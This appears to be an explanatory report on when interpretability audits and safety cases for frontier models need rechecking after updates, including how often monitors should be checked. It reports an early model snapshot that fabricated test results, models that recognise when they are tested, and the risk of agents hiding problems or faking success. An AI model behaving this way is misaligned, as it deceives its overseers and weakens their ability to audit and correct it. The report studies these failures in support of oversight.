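| Mythos 5.1 | Verbalizer analysis of worrying transcripts | Early snapshot |

Developers may have good reasons to study earlier versions. Training a dictionary or verbalizer takes time, and a developer that waited for the final weights would have to delay the release or rush the analysis. Bad behaviour can also be easier to study before training has reduced it. The Mythos Preview experiments on destructive actions used a previous version, in which the problem was more pronounced. This helps researchers find mechanisms, but it doesn't show how much the same mechanisms matter in the released model.

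For Mythos 5.1, researchers used a verbalizer to examine transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged. In one, an early snapshot of the model claimed that a new strategy for a computer game had won "decisively" in its test runs, although it had no way to run the game. The verbalizer's output described the passage as invented. Anthropic found similar patterns in earlier models and saw no sign of significant misalignment. The released model also went through an automated behavioural audit of about 4,100 investigations, so there is far more evidence about its behaviour than about the internal causes.

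Changes in method make it harder to follow a finding from one model to the next. Researchers suppressed the same three kinds of direction related to tests and monitoring in both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. In Mythos Preview, suppressing each kind moderately increased misaligned behaviour. In Mythos 5, suppressing only one of them clearly both reduced remarks about tests and increased misaligned behaviour, and some control directions changed the misalignment score by a similar amount. But the steering in Mythos 5 was a tenth as strong relative to the size of the activations, so the experiments cannot show whether the newer model depended less on recognising a test.

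### How much outsiders can check

These analyses have an important advantage over the experiments on small models because they cover models that people use for real work, after the long and varied training that developers give them. But Anthropic chose which transcripts and experiments to publish, and the examples from its training monitors are a few "out of many more". Outside researchers without access to the weights, dictionaries and verbalizers cannot repeat the work.

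Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviewed how transparent and verifiable that card is, and compared it with earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers examined the documents but did not evaluate the models, so their analysis is not a replication. OpenAI's study of the toxic persona feature also compared a frontier model's internals before and after training, but its fine-tunes were experiments rather than steps towards a release.

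Few comparisons between snapshots include enough data to estimate how often a finding still holds in a later snapshot. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments include prompt counts, rates and random controls, but they cover only one group of related features. The Mythos Preview finding covers features more generally but has no rate. Neither lets another developer calculate the chance that a particular audit result will hold after post-training.

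### The weight of internal evidence in risk assessments

Anthropic treats analyses of model internals as one part of a broader safety argument. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" among its evidence, along with experience with earlier models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview also cites experience with earlier models and adds evidence from monitoring the training process.

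Anthropic gave four reasons for being fairly confident that it could detect major alignment problems in Mythos 5, even though the model often recognised tests. One was that when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, the changes in its behaviour were generally limited. Another was that earlier models had behaved in use much as expected from their tests. Anthropic thought it "unlikely, though possible" that this would change dramatically between models as similar as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

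In July, Anthropic made a similar comparison in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The company had already judged the alignment risk from Fable 5 to be very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new alignment properties that worried the company. With this kind of argument, a developer can extend a conclusion from one model to another without assuming that any particular circuit or feature has survived. Its weakness is that two models can behave alike in tests and differ internally, as Jiang and colleagues found with models that refused equally often but were not equally easy to push into compliance.

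In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios attributed the change to a series of recent cybersecurity incidents in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic repeated the higher estimate for Mythos 5.1, saying that the incidents, which involved its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, had made it more uncertain.

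## When a safety case needs a new audit

Comparing a new model with earlier ones, as Anthropic does, is not enough when a developer's safety case relies on a particular probe or circuit. After the coding update, the chat assistant's developer must decide which findings to recheck, how thoroughly to recheck them, and whether to delay the release until the results are in.

### How an audit finding supports a safety case

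*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The *objectives* define what counts as safe enough. In the paper's sketch of a case, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The *arguments* break the objectives into smaller claims, and the *evidence* supports those claims. The *scope* gives the conditions under which the case holds, including how the developer trained the model and who can use it. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

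An interpretability finding is usually evidence for one of the smaller claims in a safety case. The claim that the assistant rarely helps anyone build a weapon might rest on two smaller claims, that it refuses almost all such requests and that a monitor catches most of the rest. If the model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and the monitor catches 95 per cent of the rest, then of 100,000 harmful requests, 2,000 get past the model and 100 get past both. If the coding update lowers every monitor score by 1.3, as in the earlier example, the monitor catches only 64 per cent and 720 requests get past both, although the model refuses as often as before.

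The old audit report is still accurate about the old checkpoint, but the safety case fails because it assumes that the released weights resemble the audited ones in the relevant respects. The developer may never have written that assumption down, but could make it a separate claim, such as "the monitor's error rates on the released weights are within these limits", with its own evidence and date. Reviewers could then see which part of the case an update affects.

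In its *Risk Report* for August 2026, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models. An outdated interpretability finding would mainly weaken one of the four lines of support for this claim, the alignment assessment. The other three would remain: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models.

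More depends on other claims in the same report, such as the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without Anthropic noticing. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post, points out that many later claims treat the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence of low risk, which makes sense only if models are unlikely to hide misbehaviour. If an update cast doubt on the oversight claim, Anthropic would have to reconsider those later claims too.

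Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a fragment of a safety case with seven components that all had to be true. To have 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If one component were an audit finding, and an update lowered the developer's confidence in it to 80 per cent, confidence in the conclusion would fall to 0.993⁶ × 0.80 ≈ 0.77.

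This calculation treats the components as independent and gives each only one source of support. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim could improve the result. If the assistant's developer also had behavioural tests of the new weights, it would lose less confidence after an update.

### Keeping the argument up to date

The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for additional training using up to about 10 per cent of the pretraining compute. Beyond those limits, the case expires and the developer has to prepare a new one. The model in the sketch used 10²⁶ operations in pretraining, so the limit on further training is about 10²⁵ operations.

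A compute limit makes sense for their example safety case, which is based on the claim that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. More training usually makes a model more capable, so the developer can set the limit with a safety margin. Interpretability findings may stop being valid after far less training, since OpenAI reversed misalignment in GPT-4o in 35 training steps.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to writing safety cases mainly for deployment. They come from safety assurance, where engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. They argue that in most work on frontier AI, people instead test a finished model and call it safe because the tests found no problem. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout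 development as well as successful test flights.

A developer who followed this advice would plan audits around the training run. Before the coding update, they would ask how the new rewards might affect refusals, choose what to measure, and save the checkpoints needed for comparison. The safety case would then include evidence about both the resulting model and how its weights changed. Feakins and colleagues also warn against separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

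Feakins and colleagues base their argument on practice in other industries, where a component normally stays as its engineers built it. A few hours of training can change a language model throughout, so maintaining its safety case could take much more work. They also acknowledge the danger of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. More frequent updates could make this worse if the developer only changes the date and version number.

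Cârlan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed automating part of the maintenance. A developer would link claims to measurable safety indicators, and software would check whether the argument still matches the current system. For the assistant, one indicator could be the monitor's false-positive rate. If the rate went outside its limits, the software would mark the claim about the monitor, and every claim that depends on it, for review. People would still have to choose the indicators and decide whether the original argument was sound. The software also could not detect a problem that none of the indicators measures, such as a new mechanism for deception.

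### The rules in force

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out safety and security rules that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can adopt voluntarily to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Before releasing a model, a developer who has signed the code must complete a full risk assessment and write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The assistant's developer could list a doubling of the monitor's false-positive rate as one of these conditions.

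The developer must update the report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. One example in the code is further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full assessment before offering the changed model. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model's capabilities and propensities haven't materially changed.

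Between full assessments, the code requires lighter checks at points the developer chooses, which can be based on time, training compute or stage of development. The developer can automate these checks but must investigate further if the results warrant it. In a full assessment, the developer can reuse any earlier work that is "still appropriate", but needs some evidence about the new weights to know whether an earlier interpretability audit qualifies.

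A developer can avoid some requirements, including external evaluation and the six-monthly update, by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario, and it must not score higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, except for negligible or harmless increases. The models must also have no known differences, including in their safety measures, that could materially increase the risk.

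For capabilities, this is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work. It gives weaker support for relying on an old interpretability audit, because models with the same benchmark scores can differ internally, as Jiang and colleagues showed with models that refused equally often. The condition about known differences would cover a monitor the developer knew had stopped working, but a developer who hadn't tested the monitor might not know of any difference.

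Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it finds that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

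The assistant's coding update might meet neither of these conditions, even if it broke a monitor. Anthropic also promises to keep its safety practices in line with its Risk Reports, or to report noteworthy changes. But an update can change a monitor's error rates even if the developer keeps using the monitor exactly as described.

Both documents mention evidence from a model's internals, but neither requires a new audit when those internals change. Samwald and colleagues require developers to give evaluation teams adequate access, including to activations and gradients where appropriate. Anthropic plans alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate mechanistic interpretability once its models can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. An outdated probe or circuit could matter under either document if it undermined the wider safety argument, but the developer would have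 to make that connection.

Earlier company policies had more mechanical triggers. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

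Anthropic timed its evaluations by a fourfold increase in effective compute and by a time limit, which it extended from three months to six in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy web page that one round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline and that the extra time improved the results. According to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had led teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more thorough ones.

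### Calendar, compute and event triggers

A *calendar trigger* requires an audit after a fixed time, a *compute trigger* after a fixed amount of training, and an *event trigger* after a specified change. The table shows how three possible rules would apply to the assistant if two weeks of coding training used 3 per cent of the pretraining compute.

| Change | Audit every six months | Audit after 10% extra compute | Audit after any change in weights |
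|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of coding training | Up to six months late | No audit | Immediate |
| A 35-step fine-tune | Up to six months late | No audit | Immediate |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Up to six months late | No audit | Immediate |
| Many new users, same weights | Up to six months late | No audit | No audit |

Calendar triggers are easy for outsiders to verify and can prompt an audit after changes that nobody thought to list, such as a new group of users. But a developer who updates the assistant every two weeks would release about 13 versions between six-monthly audits. Compute triggers suit claims about capabilities, where a developer can estimate a safety margin. Interpretability findings have no comparable margin, because a short fine-tune can change them more than a long one.

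Event triggers suit interpretability findings better because they respond to the change that might invalidate the audit. They also have to cover changes outside the model's weights. A new user population can make a monitor's test prompts unrepresentative, and a new tool can give an old mechanism more serious effects. The developer should record such changes and decide which audit claims each one affects.

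Small changes can also add up. If the false-positive rate rises by 10 per cent with each update, it never doubles from one version to the next, but after 13 updates it is 1.1¹³ ≈ 3.5 times the original. The developer should compare every new version with both the previous version and the last one that passed a full audit. A compute trigger should also count all the training since that audit. If each update adds 3 per cent, the assistant would pass a cumulative limit of 10 per cent on its fourth update.

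### An illustrative schedule

The best arrangement is probably a quick check after every update, a closer look when the check gives a worrying result, and a calendar limit in case the checks miss something. The next table shows what this could look like for the assistant. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any existing standard, so a developer would have to adjust them to the system and the possible harm.

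| Audit claim | Check after every update | Investigate if | Repeat the full audit of this claim if |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Representation:* a middle layer encodes harmfulness | Refit the probe, along with a control probe on random labels | AUROC falls below the range from repeated fits on the audited checkpoint | Refitted probes also do badly at nearby layers |
| *Monitoring:* the probe catches 95% of harmful requests at 1% false positives | Run the frozen probe at its old threshold on 1,000 harmless and 500 harmful prompts | It flags 17 or more, or 4 or fewer, of the harmless prompts, or catches under 93% of the harmful ones | A new threshold does not restore both error rates, or the developer has used the probe in training |
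| *Causal:* certain components produce refusals | Repeat the original interventions on 200 stored prompts | Necessity or sufficiency is outside the range from repeated audits of the old checkpoint | The components no longer account for most refusals |
| *Absence:* the model has no mechanism for deceiving users | Review the new training data and rewards, and compare features in the two checkpoints | Training could have rewarded deception, or an unexplained new feature affects behaviour | The investigation leaves either concern unresolved, or six months have passed since the last full search |

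Suppose the frozen probe flags 23 of the 1,000 harmless prompts after the coding update and catches 97 per cent of the harmful ones. The developer resets the threshold on separate prompts, which brings both error rates back within their limits. A refitted probe does as well as before. The representation and monitoring claims don't need a new audit, but the developer has to record the new threshold and its test results in the safety case.

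The causal check has a worse result. Removing the refusal components reduced refusals by 64 to 75 per cent in repeated audits of the old checkpoint, but now reduces them by only 40 per cent. The components no longer account for most refusals, so the auditors have to search for another mechanism. The model may refuse just as reliably through that mechanism, but nobody has tested how easily users could get around it.

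The absence claim takes the most work to maintain. Reinforcement learning on code can reward a model for faking success, so the developer checks whether the assistant has learned to deceive users about its work. Comparing features between the two checkpoints can guide this search, but it would miss a mechanism already in both. If the developer can't rule out deception, it has to repeat the full search or stop relying on the claim.

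Whether a result outside the limits should block a release depends on how much the safety case relies on the monitor. If it relies heavily on the monitor, the developer should wait for the investigation. If the monitor is one of several safeguards that could each prevent the harm, the developer might release the update with a temporary restriction. Samwald and colleagues similarly require developers to test a safety measure more thoroughly the more the developers' conclusion about risk depends on it.

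### How many prompts a check needs

With a small sample, a monitor can seem to get better or worse by chance. If a monitor flags a fraction p of harmless prompts, the approximate 95 per cent margin of error for a sample of n prompts is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and 1,000 prompts, the 95 per cent margin of sampling error is 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000) ≈ 0.0062, or about 0.6 percentage points. If the monitor hasn't changed, it will usually flag between 5 and 16 of the prompts. The schedule therefore calls for an investigation if the monitor flags 17 or more, or 4 or fewer.

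If the true rate has doubled to 2 per cent, the monitor will flag 20 prompts on average. The check will detect the doubling about 78 per cent of the time, when the count is 17 or more. The table gives results for larger samples, with limits that produce a similar number of false alarms.

| Harmless prompts | Margin of error at a 1% rate | Chance of detecting a rise to 2% | Chance of detecting a fall to 0.5% |
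|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.62 points | 78% | 44% |
| 2,000 | ±0.44 points | 96% | 70% |
| 5,000 | ±0.28 points | Over 99% | 99% |

A fall in false positives also matters, because the monitor may be missing more harmful requests. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the developer would fail to detect a halving of the false positive rate more than half the time. Labelled harmful prompts give a more direct test. If the true detection rate is 95 per cent, 500 of these prompts give a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, so a fall to 90 per cent would usually be clear.

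These calculations assume that the prompts are independent and resemble real traffic. A thousand rewordings of ten questions contain much less information than a thousand different questions. The average can also hide a failure for one group of users. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts are legitimate questions about network security, and their false-positive rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent. The monitor would then flag about 5 of these and 9.5 of the others, and the total of 14.5 is within the normal range. The assistant's developer should have a separate, larger set of security questions, because the coding update is likely to affect them.

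An unchanged monitor will also fall outside the limits about 5 per cent of the time. A developer with 200 monitors can expect about ten false alarms per update and resolve most of them by repeating the check on new prompts.

Sample size also matters when auditors claim that a mechanism is absent. If they plant ten known mechanisms in copies of the model and find them all, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the search finds more than about 74 per cent of such mechanisms, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Applying that figure to real mechanisms assumes that they are as easy to find as the planted ones, which may well be false.

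### Fine-tuning by third parties

Many people who deploy a model fine-tune it first, and the developer may never see the result. How much the developer can check depends on who holds the weights.

If customers fine-tune through the developer's own service, the developer has both the new weights and the training data. It can run the old monitors on each customer's version before that version answers any requests, and reset the thresholds automatically. At a large scale, the developer would still need to select which cases people review. With 10,000 new versions a month and one monitor on each, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would send about 500 unchanged monitors for further checks. A second automated check on new prompts would remove most of these, and people could examine the rest.

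Checking monitors isn't enough if a customer is trying to remove the safeguards. An auditing agent that reads the training data, like the one Egler and colleagues tested, would catch some of these attempts but miss others. The developer could also limit what customers can do, for example by letting only approved users train on some kinds of data.

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them privately, and no schedule of re-audits can cover versions the developer doesn't know about. The developer can still fine-tune the model in several ways before release, with both ordinary and harmful data, and repeat the audit on each result. Samwald and colleagues require safety measures to be robust against fine-tuning attacks, with the model's release strategy taken into account.

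These trials are mainly informative about similar updates, as the fragile Llama model built by Bakman and colleagues showed. The safety case for an open model should therefore not depend on a probe or refusal circuit surviving unknown training. It would need to show that the model is acceptably safe even if people remove these safeguards, perhaps because the model lacks the dangerous capability.

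Organisations that fine-tune an open model for honest purposes could do their own checks if the developer published what they need, including the probe's weights, its threshold, the layer it reads, the test prompts and the results on the original model. A bank that adapted the model for customer service could then rerun the checks within hours. The same information would help an attacker train a model to evade the probe, so the developer might publish one set of probes and keep others private. But a private probe would be of little use to the bank unless the developer ran it on the bank's model.

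### Models that keep learning in deployment

The schedule assumes that a developer trains a model, checks it and then releases it with fixed weights. A model whose weights keep changing while people use it has no fixed version to audit. Even an accurate audit could be out of date by the time the auditors finish their report.

The simplest solution is for the developer to train a copy of the model on experience collected from users, and to check the copy before it replaces the version in use. If the copy fails, users stay on the old version. The model learns more slowly this way, but every version in use has passed the checks. The developer also needs to save each version so that auditors can later find when a problem began.

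Some products might need faster learning. If the developer checked a monitor every hour using the limits in the schedule, there would be more than one false alarm a day even if the monitor hadn't changed. Investigating only when the monitor flags at least 22 of 1,000 harmless prompts would reduce false alarms from high counts to about one every two months. A single check would then detect a doubling of the false-positive rate to 2 per cent only about 36 per cent of the time. If the rate stayed at that level and the developer used new prompts each hour, at least one of five checks would detect it about 89 per cent of the time.

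Five hours could be too long to wait when a failure is dangerous, and the test covers only rises in the false-positive rate. Hourly checks of causal and absence claims would be much harder. The developer could restrict learning to a small adapter and switch the adapter off when a check fails, which would restore the audited weights. Limiting how far the weights can change might also help, but existing guarantees are too loose for large models.

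If each user's assistant learns separately, the developer has as many models as users. It could run automated checks on all of them but do full audits on only a few. Those few should include the models that have changed most, because a random sample could easily miss a rare problem. Small changes can matter too, so auditing some models at random would still be useful.

Some assistants learn without changing their weights, by saving notes and reading them in later conversations. The weights are still the ones that were audited, but the notes can produce activations unlike any in the audit. A monitor tested on short, isolated requests might perform differently once the assistant has months of saved notes. The developer should add realistic notes to the test prompts and repeat the checks as the notes grow, even without further training.

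### The cost of frequent audits

A developer could object that this much auditing would slow development and take experts away from more useful safety work. Anthropic's experience with three-month evaluations supports this concern. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most of the risk evaluations they cover. If a full interpretability audit took as long, an assistant updated every two weeks would have two newer versions by the time the auditors finished.

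The schedule saves staff time by reserving full audits for the updates that seem to need them. Suppose a full audit takes 40 days of staff time and the assistant is updated 26 times a year. Auditing every update would take 1,040 days. If routine checks take one day per update, eight updates need five days of investigation each, and three need a full audit, the total is 26 + 40 + 120 = 186 days. The actual saving depends on how often the checks find problems.

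Developers can automate much of the routine work. Running a stored probe on a few thousand prompts takes little compute, and software can repeat the original interventions and compare the results with earlier ones. AI agents could also investigate unusual results, but they might make mistakes or have reasons to hide a problem. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends considering whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence used to assess them. People should therefore review a sample of the cases that agents dismiss, and the model under audit shouldn't be the only one checking the results.

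Triage saves money, but the cheap checks will sometimes miss a problem. The developer can estimate this risk by doing a full audit on a few updates that passed every check. If those audits often find something important, the limits are too loose or the checks measure the wrong things.

Triage helps least with a claim that something is absent from the model, because no quick check can replace a new search. If the developer lacks the resources to repeat the search after major training, it should remove the claim from the safety case and rely on other safeguards, such as restricting what the assistant can do without human approval.
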